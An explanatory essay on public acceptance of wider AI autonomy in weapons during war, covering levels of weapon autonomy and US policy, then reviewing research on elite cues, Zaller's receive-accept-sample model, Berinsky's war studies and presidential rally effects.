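# Elite cues, rally effects and public acceptance of wider AI autonomy in war

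## The question and the concepts it needs

A government at war could announce that its AI systems may select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, and tell the public that the war requires it. Whether people would accept this depends partly on how they form opinions in wartime, which political scientists have long studied, and partly on what they already think of weapons that select their own targets.

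Parts of such an announcement already exist in American policy. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on military AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, complained that competitors use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and gave the Secretary of War 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The order stops well short of removing human approval and keeps commanders accountable, but its appeal to rivals' conduct is one half of a necessity argument, which claims that people must accept a weapon or measure because the war, or a rival's conduct, leaves no acceptable alternative. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that senior defence officials have put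 this more bluntly, saying that the United States may be compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

### Levels of AI autonomy

AI autonomy is the share of a military decision left to an AI system. Four levels cover most of the cases people argue about.

At the lowest level, the AI gives advice, which a human may reject. The Pentagon's Maven system works this way. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven puts on one screen what commanders used to look up in eight or nine separate systems, and an officer can select a target and then choose how to strike it by clicking. Advice can speed up a war considerably. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in Iran within about a week, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) describes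 AI's role in the campaign as critical. At that pace, it is unclear how much thought officers give each decision.

At the next level of autonomy, the AI can find and follow a target, but a person must approve each attack. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

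At the supervised level, with a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Such weapons usually defend a ship or base against a saturation attack, in which missiles arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise, exempts such defences from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, provided they fire at objects and not at people.

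At the top level of autonomy, no human takes part once the weapon is active. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing *The New York Times*. The drone had no link to an operator. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) adds that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks, but it failed to clear a building and blew up beside sheltering civilians. The drone therefore did not select the people it killed. An earlier case, from about 2024, comes closer to a machine selecting human targets. A Ukrainian drone maker says that a swarm of ten drones near Bakhmut found targets with AI and killed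 at least two soldiers, though this account depends on the word of someone inside the industry.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision once it has been activated. The term covers both supervised ship defences and unsupervised drones, which is awkward because most people would probably feel differently about the two. The highest level of autonomy is not entirely new. Israel's Harpy, a drone that seeks out and destroys enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

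The levels of autonomy are hard to separate because it is not always clear whether a human has chosen the target. Under the Department of Defense definitions, an operator who selects a particular formation of enemy tanks has chosen the target, so the weapon is only "semi-autonomous". That is not true of an operator who names a model of tank and leaves the weapon to find one. Just Security raises the case of a formation that scatters before the drones arrive, so that they search for its members one at a time, and finds no clear answer in the department's directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, would treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, Maven's successors could become autonomous weapons without any change to the missiles.

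A weapon's autonomy depends as much on what its users permit as on how it is engineered. The Altius could plausibly run with less human involvement than Anduril's customers reportedly allow. A government could therefore widen AI autonomy overnight by changing the orders that govern weapons it already owns.

In the United States, such an order would not necessarily break a rule. Officials and commentators often cite a requirement for a human in the loop, but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy contains no such requirement. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. A human decision about when, where and why to release a weapon can satisfy it. Britain promises "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional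 development site, which is similarly flexible wording. A leader could therefore move much closer to the top level while still complying with the official wording.

Congress may narrow the gap. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft language requiring autonomous systems to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or shut them down. On a plain reading, the law would then allow no more autonomy than supervised operation. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

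### Two accounts of wartime opinion

There are two rival explanations of why people support or oppose a war. The older and more familiar one is that they judge it for themselves. They watch the casualties, the progress of the fighting and the chances of success, and turn against the war when it seems to be doing more harm than good. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers, calls the link between battlefield events and public support conventional wisdom.

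The rival explanation is that most people know little about any war, so they borrow a judgment from someone they trust. Few could give the casualty figures, and fewer could assess a campaign. An elite cue is a public position taken by a leader, party, officer or other prominent figure that people use to guide their own view. A predisposition, meaning a lasting value or loyalty such as attachment to a party, makes a person readier to accept some messages than others. Political awareness, meaning how much a person follows and understands politics, affects whether a message reaches them at all. Researchers usually measure it with factual questions. On this account, a war keeps its support while leaders agree about it and loses support, mainly among the opposition's followers, when leaders disagree. In a passage that MIT Political Science quotes, the political scientist Adam Berinsky, a leading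 defender of this view, grants that attacks such as Pearl Harbor changed opinion but holds that support for America's wars mostly followed conflict between parties and groups at home.

The two accounts predict different public reactions to an announcement about AI weapons. If people judge by events, their support depends on whether the weapons save soldiers' lives, whether they kill the wrong people, and whether the war goes better. A disaster like the one in Zaporizhzhia, caused by one's own side, could undo support whatever leaders said about it. If people follow cues, the reaction of the opposition party and well-known officers in the first days matters more, and the same disaster would reduce support mainly if prominent people made an issue of it.

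The two accounts are hard to tell apart in practice because bad news from the front also gives politicians a reason to speak out, so a drop in support after a defeat fits either one. Each account may also be right about different people, or about different months of the same war.

The rally effect is a rapid rise in approval of a national leader during an international crisis, an attack or the start of a war. Leader approval is a judgment of the person in office, while policy support is agreement with a particular measure, so one can rise without the other. A rally therefore doesn't guarantee a leader public support for any weapons policy he chooses. A voter may think that the president is handling an attack well and still not want machines deciding whom to kill.

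### How researchers measure opinion

Most of the evidence comes from polls. Pollsters track opinion over time by asking a fresh sample the same question at intervals. This shows that opinion moved and roughly when, but seldom why, since other things usually happen in the same week as a presidential speech.

A survey experiment gives better evidence of cause. Researchers divide people at random into groups, give each group different information and compare their answers. For example, 1,000 people might read that the army wants to let AI systems attack without human approval, and half of them might also read that the enemy already does so. If 40 percent of those who read only about the plan support it, compared with 48 percent of those who also read about the enemy, the extra information is the likely reason for the difference, because random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike.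 The weakness is that conditions differ outside the experiment, where people either hear the government's argument many times, along with opponents' replies, or never hear it.

A change from 40 to 48 percent is a rise of eight percentage points, or of 20 percent, because eight is a fifth of forty. Press reports confuse the two often enough that it is worth checking which one a figure refers to.

Part of any such gap may be due to chance, because a sample rarely matches the population exactly. The margin of error gives the range within which the true figure probably lies. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries. If each country's sample is treated as random, its margin is about three percentage points either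 way when opinion splits evenly.

Comparisons are less certain than single figures because both figures carry error. Between two polls of 1,000 people each, a change has to exceed about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In the imagined experiment, with 500 people in a group, the threshold is about six points, so a difference of eight points would exceed it but a difference of five would not. Small subgroups carry even more error. If a poll includes 300 Republicans, the margin of error on their answers is nearly six points either way, so an apparent change in the party's opinion may be due to chance.

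A survey's margin of error does not include the effect of question wording. One item in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues describes an AI-controlled defence system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, and asks how appropriate that is. Another asks the same people whether they agree that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. A person could sincerely approve of the defence system and also agree with the ban. The items differ in framing, which means presenting an issue so that some considerations, such as necessity or danger, weigh more than others. The words "defence" and "enemy" encourage approval of the system, while "life and death" encourages support for the ban.

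Jungherr and colleagues use a seven-point answer scale, from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate", so the reported level of support will depend on whether an analyst counts a five as support or only a six or seven. Their six items cover advice, human involvement in the decision and full autonomy, each in a lethal and a non-lethal version. They omit a weapon that acts alone while an operator stands ready to stop it, which may well be the level a cautious government would announce first. The fieldwork took place in January 2026, some weeks before the American strikes on Iran began, so the American answers cannot show how that war affected opinion.

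### What counts as public resistance

Public resistance here means opposition in opinion that many people share, that survives the government's arguments and that prominent people voice. A poll in which most people dislike autonomous weapons meets only the first condition if nobody has told them that the enemy has such weapons or that soldiers will die without them. A survey experiment can present these arguments and measure how much opposition remains, and repeated polls can show whether it lasts for months. The third condition matters because opposition that no party leader, general or other known figure takes up gives people little to rally round and, on the elite-cue account, is likely to fade.

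"Many" has no natural threshold. A steady majority against the measure would clearly qualify. Firm opposition from forty percent of the public, led by a major party, probably would too, although it would matter whether those people object to the weapons or to the president who announced them. A fall in the president's approval does not count as resistance to AI autonomy, and neither does opposition to the war itself. People who answer "don't know" count on neither side. A petition by engineers or a protest outside a ministry shows that some people care a great deal, but it does not show that many people do.

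People must also have heard of the change before they can oppose it, and the government has some control over whether they do. The directive allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon in cases of "urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires notice to Congress of any such waiver, but that notice reaches far fewer people than a televised address. Low opposition to a measure that hardly anyone has heard of would therefore be weak evidence of acceptance. The political scientist Maxey, writing on what past wars have done to American democracy, sees leaders who misuse or bypass public consent as a greater danger than public opinion itself. Whether leaders give way when the public does object is a separate question, because a government can go ahead despite real resistance.

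## How people adopt the views of party leaders

Most research on elite cues builds on the receive-accept-sample model, which the political scientist John Zaller set out in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. The model, named after its three steps, describes how politicians' statements shape the answers people give pollsters and predicts which people will change their minds.

### Receiving, accepting and sampling

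A person receives a message by coming across it and understanding it. People who follow politics closely receive far more messages than people who don't. In *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, Magazinnik (2020) quotes Zaller's rule for acceptance, which is that people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the conflict. A Democrat who hears that the army needs a new weapon, and doesn't know that her party's leaders oppose it, has no particular reason to object. Uninformed people therefore accept most of the few messages they receive.

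When a person accepts a message, it is added to what Zaller calls their considerations, the separate reasons and impressions they already hold about an issue. Many people hold some on both sides. When a pollster asks for their view, they average over whichever considerations come to mind, which are mostly recent ones. In the simplest version, someone with three accessible reasons for a policy and one against it will answer in favour three times out of four. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a review of his own book, Zaller (2012) imagines a man who wants government services but hates taxes. Around the April tax deadline, he tells a pollster to cut services. A few months later, having just seen a report on teacher layoffs, he might answer the other way.

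People often change their answers to the same policy question. Interviewers asked the same Americans in 1990 and 1992 whether the government should provide more or fewer services, using a seven-point scale. Only 22 percent chose the same point both times, and another 32 percent stayed roughly where they had been. Of the rest, some moved by three points or more, and others had no opinion in at least one interview. Zaller accepts that part of this instability comes from the difficulty of turning a feeling into a number, but he attributes much of it to people who have never made up their minds.

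The first two steps each have an equation. In simplified form, for a person with political awareness *A* and sympathy *S* for the message:

P(receive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₀ + *a*₁*A*)))

P(accept, once received) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ − *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*S*)))

Both are logistic curves, which keep the result between 0 and 1 whatever numbers go into them. The constant *a*₀ is larger for a message that fills the news, and *a*₁ sets how much awareness helps a person to hear it. In the acceptance equation, *b*₀ stands for how easy the message is to believe, *b*₁ for how much awareness helps people to resist it, and *b*₂ for the pull of their predispositions. A very sympathetic person sits near the flat top of the curve, where awareness makes hardly any difference. The chance that someone's opinion changes is the product of the two:

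P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

Awareness raises one factor and can lower the other, so the people whose views change most are sometimes those who are moderately informed.

### What happens when leaders agree, and when they split

In this hypothetical example, a president calls for a new weapon. The example covers only followers of the opposition party, and all its figures are invented.

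| Awareness | Chance of receiving | Accept, if their own leaders oppose it | Change | Accept, if their own leaders endorse it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

If the opposition's leaders are against the weapon, the president has the most success with their moderately politically aware followers, and he persuades a quarter of them. The least aware seldom hear him, while the most aware hear him but know that their own leaders disagree. If the opposition's leaders endorse the weapon, their more aware followers have no such reason to resist, and the share who come to support it rises with awareness to 72 percent. The least aware respond the same way in both cases because they don't know what their leaders think.

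When party leaders agree on a policy, better-informed people in both parties support it more, which Zaller calls the mainstream effect. A split among leaders instead polarizes opinion, and party conflict over a war shows up first among people who read the news. Suppose that the president's own followers accept his message at a rate of 0.8, regardless of their awareness. The gap between the two parties' followers is then zero among the least aware, 15 points in the middle group and 63 points among the most aware.

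The example so far leaves out the opposition's message. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, had already proposed a version of the model with two opposing messages, and adding the second message changes the result. Suppose the critics are quieter than the president, and their message reaches 5, 20 and 80 percent of the low-, middle- and high-awareness groups. If 80 percent of the opposition followers who hear it accept it, it moves 4, 16 and 64 percent of them in the three groups against the weapon. Subtracting these figures from the president's gains gives a rough measure of net movement. The low and middle groups shift towards the weapon by 12 and 9 points, and the most aware group shifts away from it by 55.

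Something like this happened over Vietnam between 1964 and 1966, when moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller treats this split as the clearest sign that opinion depends on what people hear. On his reading, the moderately informed had heard the prominent case for war but not the less publicised case against it. If liberals had simply been reasoning their way to opposition at different speeds, the moderately informed would have had no obvious reason to become more supportive first.

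Support for wage and price controls in 1971 illustrates the mainstream effect. In late summer, with inflation close to 7 percent, President Nixon announced controls, a sharp break with his administration's policy, and commentators across the political spectrum applauded. Researchers at Columbia University happened to be surveying political activists at the time, and Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37 to 82 percent almost overnight. Support among Democratic activists, who mostly favoured controls already, hardly changed. Support among the general public rose by about ten points over the following weeks. Activists are a small and unusually loyal group, but one might also expect them to have firm views on state control of prices, and most of those who had opposed it changed their position after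 a single speech.

### Where the model fails

Agnieszka Dobrzynska and André Blais tested the model on the 1988 Canadian election, in which the main issue was free trade with the United States. The governing Conservatives wanted an agreement, and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed it. Interviewers questioned about 80 voters on each of the campaign's 47 days, 3,609 in all. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, found that 65 percent of the most aware third knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30 percent of the least aware third, which fits the model's reception step. The results did not fit the acceptance step. Among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no better than anyone else at bringing their opinion on free trade into line with their predispositions. The model also predicts that, among voters inclined against the agreement,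 opinion will shift more for the most aware, but their estimated chance of supporting it fell by 0.55 over the campaign, compared with 0.66 for the least aware.

Zaller's theory can accommodate this, because it predicts that awareness matters less when a message is loud and familiar. But Dobrzynska and Blais object that there is no agreed measure of loudness or familiarity, so a defender of the model can explain almost any result after the fact. Zaller partly concedes this. He admits that the model can fit so many patterns in a single survey that it doesn't really explain them, and he relies instead on studies that track opinion as messages change. War is about as loud as political news gets, so the sharp differences by awareness in the worked example may be smaller in practice than the table suggests.

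Coppock (2016) ran twenty survey experiments and found that people given new information shifted their views slightly towards it whatever their ideology or starting opinion, and that most of these changes lasted at least ten days. The resistance step does not predict this for people whose values conflict with the message. Outside an experiment, however, an opponent of the policy will usually hear her own side's answer as well. Coppock's result therefore counts mostly against the idea that opponents cannot be persuaded, and less against the idea that they seldom hear an argument unanswered.

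The model also fits some issues better than others. When George W. Bush was president and running a budget deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important. Under Barack Obama, Republicans were the more concerned party, and in both periods the gap was widest among the best informed. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, whose work Zaller discusses, found a different pattern on abortion. They followed the same people from 1982 to 1997 and found abortion views almost as stable as party loyalty, with correlations over the period of 0.59 for abortion and 0.63 for party. Many people who cared strongly about abortion, especially women, changed party rather than their views.

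How far party leaders could move opinion on autonomous weapons depends largely on whether people respond to the weapons more as they do to the deficit or as they do to abortion. The deficit seems the better comparison because the weapons are new and technical, and few people have had reason to form a lasting view of them. But the thought of a machine deciding whom to kill might provoke a moral reaction closer to the one that abortion does.

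### Berinsky's evidence from two wars

Zaller's model covers politics in general. Adam Berinsky applied it to war in a 2007 article and then a book, drawing on opinion polls from the 1940s that scholars had barely used for sixty years. He argues that support for war mostly follows domestic party conflict.

In January 1941, eleven months before Pearl Harbor, pollsters asked Americans whether it was more important to help England or to stay out of the war. Berinsky grouped respondents by their support for President Roosevelt, based on their 1940 vote and their approval of him, and by how much they knew. According to the appendix to Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009), the knowledge test asked people to name four European leaders and the country where the Greek and Italian armies were fighting (Albania). Politicians were still arguing about intervention, and the gap between the answers of Roosevelt's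 supporters and opponents was wider among people who knew more. In March 1943, when pollsters asked whether the United States should take an active part in an international organisation after the war, the gap no longer grew with knowledge. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Opinion*, a set of lecture slides, presents the 1941 poll as a textbook case of a two-sided flow of information and the 1943 poll as a textbook case of a one-sided flow.

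The contrast is suggestive, but the two polls covered different questions, one about aid to England and the other about membership of a future international body. Much besides the tone of debate in Washington had also changed between them, including the country's entry into the war.

Berinsky argues that even the attack on Pearl Harbor did not significantly alter public opinion, because support for intervention had already risen as political leaders explained the fighting abroad. The attack did change how politicians behaved. Members of Congress from both parties lined up behind the war, and according to Good Authority the public followed them and stayed with them despite the terrible losses. The attack itself may have united the politicians, and Berinsky accepts something close to this. In his account, events matter mainly because politicians weigh the costs and benefits and then tell their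 followers what to think.

In the summer of 2004, when about 900 American troops had died in Iraq, Berinsky tested more directly whether people weigh the costs of a war for themselves. If they do, learning the true number of dead should change their support, especially if they had guessed too low. He asked a national sample to estimate the number and gave the correct figure to a randomly chosen part of it. The correction made no significant difference to support for the war. This is good evidence that people do not keep count of the deaths and adjust their opinion to match. It is weaker evidence that losses don't affect their support, because reading one number in a questionnaire is slight exposure compared with seeing a year of military funerals on the local news.

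By 2004 Democrats and Republicans were far apart on the Iraq war, yet Berinsky saw no strong and consistent antiwar position among leading Democrats that could have pulled their followers away. He explained this by arguing that people can take a cue from a leader they oppose. A Democrat may have no idea what her own party's senators think, but she knows that Bush wants the war and she doesn't trust him, so she opposes it. People need only know one politician's position and strongly dislike him. Howell and Kriner (2007), in *Political Elites and Public Support for War*, found some support for the idea in their own work on Iraq, in which appeals occasionally pushed members of the other party in the opposite direction.

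If Berinsky is right, voters who disliked a president could turn against AI weapons after he announced wider autonomy for them, even if the opposition party's leaders said nothing. But this idea also makes the elite-cue account harder to refute, since it now covers followers whose leaders are silent as well as followers who agree with their leaders. The account needs independent evidence of when dislike of a president shapes voters' opinions. Bush, for example, also led the country into Afghanistan, but the parties' followers divided very little over the early years of that war, when Democrats thought much better of him.

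### Why Democrats opposed the Iraq war

The months before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 are the hardest case for the elite-cue account, and scholars still disagree about them. When the war began, more than 90 percent of Republicans supported it, while many polls put support among Democrats below 50 percent. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the gap had usually been around twenty points. Hayes and Guardino, in *Influence from Abroad*, call the public more polarized than at the start of any other major conflict in modern American history. Yet leading Democrats had mounted little opposition. Hillary Clinton, John Kerry and most other Democratic senators voted in October 2002 to authorize force, and the mainstream news reported very little Democratic dissent in the six months before the invasion. If voters divide only after their leaders do, Democrats and Republicans should have stayed much closer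 together.

Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino think the missing cue came from abroad. Reporters like a story with two sides, and when they could not find the other side in Washington, they turned to the governments of France and other allies, British politicians and United Nations officials. These people were also newsworthy because they had some power over whether and how the war would happen. Democrats and independents who followed the news and already leaned against war heard arguments that suited their values and accepted them. Zaller describes the same process with cues from American politicians.

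Earlier scholars had mostly dismissed the idea that foreign critics could influence American opinion, because they thought Americans paid no attention to them, and several decades of research had found that such critics had little or no effect. Hayes and Guardino argue that foreign voices can matter, but only when domestic leaders fail to make a similar case prominently and the argument fits what people already believe. An announcement about AI weapons could meet these narrow conditions. If both American parties accepted the policy, allied governments might be the only opponents in the news.

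Zaller disputes the premise that Democratic leaders were silent. Sixty-one percent of House Democrats and 42 percent of Senate Democrats voted against the resolution. Al Gore, the party's last presidential candidate, attacked Bush's policy in a widely covered speech, and *The New York Times* argued that Congress should wait for the weapons inspectors. A well-informed Democrat would almost certainly have known that many in the party wanted the United Nations to approve any war first. On this reading there is little to explain, because Democratic leaders and their followers were both split. The argument depends on how much of the dissent reached ordinary viewers, and Hayes and Guardino's account of the news counts against Zaller on that point.

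Stanley Feldman, Leonie Huddy and George Marcus argue in *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion* (2012) that both sides overstate leaders' influence. They say that people can sometimes evaluate information without a party leader interpreting it for them, and that opinion before the Iraq war does not fit Zaller's model. Some journalists had reported doubts inside the intelligence agencies about Iraq's weapons, and many Democrats and some Republicans took this in. Some of the best-informed Republican voters did not back the war, even though nearly every Republican in Congress did.

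Zaller answers that these Republicans may have belonged to the party's old isolationist wing, which dislikes foreign wars unless someone has attacked the country. He accepts that the news could be a third source of messages alongside the two parties, but he doubts that it had much effect, since most Republicans still supported the war in 2003 and 2004, after the official case for it had turned out to be wrong. Polls about Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction also suggest that sceptical reporting had limited influence. Hochschild (2012), in *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?*, reports that between two-thirds and nine-tenths of Americans believed around the time of the invasion that Iraq had such weapons, despite a well-publicised report to the contrary from the United Nations inspector. Doubts spread only from the summer of 2003, when the search had found nothing. By November,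 more than half the public thought that Bush was lying or hiding important information.

Gary Jacobson's account of the Democrats is closer to the civics textbook model. According to a reading of it summarised in The Monkey Cage's *Partisan Identity and Foreign Policy* (2010), Democratic voters formed beliefs about the reasons for the war, judged the war by those beliefs and judged Bush by the war. In Berinsky's account, opinions of Bush came first and shaped opinions of the war. One of Jacobson's own findings fits poorly with the textbook model. Support for the war was higher among Republicans who did not believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, or that Saddam Hussein was involved in the attacks of September 11, than among Democrats who did. Beliefs may still have affected support within each party, but party loyalty had a larger effect.

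More than one of these explanations is probably true. A Democrat in early 2003 could have distrusted Bush, heard Gore's speech, watched the French foreign minister on television and read about the doubtful intelligence within the same few months. Poll wording makes these causes harder to separate. The 2002 National Election Study, in which 54 percent favoured military action, began its question by saying that President Bush and his advisers were discussing it, so anyone who disliked Bush had a cue before answering. Still, the case shows that a public can divide even when the opposition's most senior figures go along with the president.

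### Expected success as a rival explanation

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler developed the main rival to the elite-cue account. They agree that people do not react mechanically to casualties, but they argue that support depends on whether people expect the war to succeed. People will tolerate heavy losses if they think success is likely. When it looks unlikely, each further death reduces support, as it did in Korea and Vietnam. In their statistical models of opinion on Iraq, expectations of success predicted overall support better than anything else, according to Mystery Pollster (2005), a polling blog.

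Berinsky replies that support for a war may cause optimism about it, rather than the reverse. Someone who supports a war, perhaps because her party does, will tend to say that it is going well. An analyst who then uses her optimism to predict her support has measured the same attitude twice. Berinsky found signs of this in his survey, where perceived success looked like another measure of support for the war and shifted with what party leaders said. A poll taken at one moment cannot show which causes which. An experiment that gave people different forecasts of victory would be a better test, provided they believed the forecasts.

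In a comment in Mystery Pollster's *Iraq the Vote* (2005), he called the rival theory an interesting approach to how opinion changes over time and praised its treatment of Vietnam, but said it does a poor job of explaining why people disagree at the same moment. The Iraq polls that MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces show why this distinction is useful. On March 27, 2003, a week into the war, 69 percent of Americans said that the United States had done the right thing. On April 9, the day Baghdad fell, 81 percent said so, and a year later 52 percent did. The share who thought the war worth fighting rose from 52 percent in mid-November 2003 to 59 percent in the week after American troops captured Saddam Hussein, then fell to 48 percent by February. The timing suggests that events caused these swings, although politicians were talking about the same events.

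In a 2004 poll for *Time* and CNN, 79 percent of Republicans but only 39 percent of Democrats said the country had been right to go to war, though both groups had seen the same capture and the same casualties. If people judged the war by its prospects of success, the two parties must have seen those prospects very differently, and party cues are the most likely reason. Althaus et al. (2014) note that support for American wars tends to fall as deaths rise, but that scholars disagree about why. Some scholars take a middle position. Baum and Groeling (2010), for example, argue in *Reality Asserts Itself* that leaders have more influence on opinion early in a war and that events matter more later.

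### Cues that leaders choose not to give

Both sides of this dispute use evidence only from positions that politicians took. Twenty years after his book, Zaller came to see this as a serious flaw in his own evidence and in Berinsky's. Politicians prefer positions that they expect voters to accept, and they keep quiet when they expect to lose. A researcher who studies only the cues that leaders gave will therefore see mostly successes and overestimate how far leaders can move the public.

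His main example is Vietnam. President Kennedy told a friendly journalist in 1963 that the United States had no chance of staying in the country, but that he could not give it up to the communists and still win re-election. President Johnson had similar fears about the Republicans. Neither tried to persuade the public to accept a communist victory, presumably because neither thought it would work. Johnson instead obtained a resolution authorising force, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, and public support followed this show of unity. The polls alone do not show that the leaders had chosen their direction partly out of fear of what voters would do later.

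Zaller borrows the term latent opinion for the view that people will hold once a policy has had its effects and the other party has attacked it. Latent opinion can differ a lot from what polls record. In September 2002, Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans favoured invading Iraq if other countries took part, but only 38 percent if the United States had to go alone. On those figures, the public agreed with Democrats who wanted to wait for the United Nations. But more than a dozen of those Democrats told *The Washington Post* anonymously that colleagues who opposed Bush's strategy would vote for it because they feared a backlash. They evidently expected a vote against the war to look weak by election day, whatever people were saying in September.

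The same could happen with autonomous weapons. If opposition politicians believe that voters punish weakness in wartime, they may decline to oppose the weapons even while polls show a majority against them. That would leave the public without the prominent critics that lasting resistance needs. Even if an opposition party did attack the weapons, its followers might tell pollsters that they agreed but not hold support for the weapons against any politician. Gabriel Lenz found, as Zaller reports, that people readily adopt their party's position on major issues but give it little weight when they vote.

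People are also bad at predicting how they will react to a war. In 1988, pollsters asked Americans whether the country should send troops if Saudi Arabia needed protection from an Iranian attack, and 18 percent said yes. Less than two years later, Iraq invaded Kuwait and threatened Saudi Arabia, and more than 75 percent favoured sending troops. People answering a peacetime poll on whether machines should choose targets have to imagine a situation at least as remote.

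## Why approval of leaders jumps after an attack

The political scientist John Mueller named the rally effect in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970). He analyzed nearly 300 Gallup polls, from 1945 to January 1969, that asked Americans whether they approved of how the president was handling his job. He used regression to separate the influence of time in office, economic slumps, war and major international events.

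Mueller counted something as a rally event only if it was international, involved the United States and particularly the president directly, and was "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused" (Mueller's later book, quoted in Hetherington and Nelson's *Anatomy of a Rally Effect*, 2003). A slow build-up of troops therefore doesn't count, and neither does a hurricane. The event need not be good news. President Kennedy's popularity peaked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, though Mueller attributed this partly to Kennedy having been in office for only a few months, too short a time to have made many enemies.

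Mueller listed five types of rally event. Richard Brody extended the record to the end of the Reagan years and found that two of them, superpower summits and major developments in ongoing wars, lowered approval as often as they raised it. The other three were sudden military interventions, major diplomatic moves and technological shocks such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and more than three-quarters of 45 such events brought a rally.

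### Three American rallies

*Bush Job Approval Reflects Record "Rally" Effect* (Moore, 2001) lists the 16 gains of ten points or more in Gallup's presidential approval ratings since 1941. Seven followed some hope of peace, including a 14-point gain for President Johnson when he halted the bombing of North Vietnam. Approval rose 12 or 13 points after each of Pearl Harbor, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the seizure of American hostages in Iran. The 35-point jump after September 11, 2001 is therefore a poor guide to how much an attack normally raises a president's approval.

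These are Gallup's approval ratings, in percent, for the three cases that scholars cite most:

| Event | Before | First poll after | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage seizure in Iran, November 1979 | 32 | 38 | 58 (January 1980) | 31 (June 1980) |
| Start of the Gulf War, January 1991 | 64 | 82 | 89 (around March 1, 1991) | 50 (December 1991) |
| Attacks of September 11, 2001 | 51 | 86 | 90 (September 2001) | 66 (September 2002) |

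The size of President Carter's rally depends on where one starts counting. Iranian revolutionaries seized 66 Americans on November 4, 1979. According to Gallup's *Jimmy Carter Retrospective*, Carter's rating rose by six points at first, then to 51 percent after the Iranians released 13 hostages, and to 58 percent in the new year, by which time the Soviet Union had also invaded Afghanistan. Moore counts only the 13-point rise from 38 to 51 percent. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) puts the gain at 26 points. Carter had lost all of it by June, when most of the hostages were still captive.

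The elder George Bush had two rallies in the same crisis. His approval rose from 60 to 74 percent after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, but the gain lasted only eight weeks, and by November he was down to 54. Draeger (2026), in *How Trump's Approval Stacks Up Against Modern Wartime Presidents*, attributes the drop partly to uncertainty about the region and the price of oil, which had doubled. Bush gained 18 points in about a week when American bombing began in January, and his approval reached 89 percent after victory. It was at 70 percent six months after that peak, according to Gallup (2002), and as low as 29 percent by the summer of 1992. Gallup's *History Shows Presidential Job Approval Ratings Can Plummet Rapidly* attributes the decline mainly to the economy.

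His son's rally lasted much longer. The younger Bush stayed above 80 percent for nearly six months and above 70 percent for ten, according to Gallup. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Falls to Pre-9/11 Approval Rating* reports that he took just over two years to return to his starting point of 51 percent, and that no earlier president had kept such a gain for more than 46 weeks. But the two-year figure overstates how long the original rally lasted, because it includes a second one. Bush had dropped to 58 percent by March 2003, and the invasion of Iraq then lifted him to 71. Without that, he might have been back at 51 percent well before the autumn.

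Carter's approval fell by about five points a month from its peak, the elder Bush's by about four and the younger Bush's by about two. A government that wanted to use a rally as cover for an unpopular announcement would usually have months, not years, to make it.

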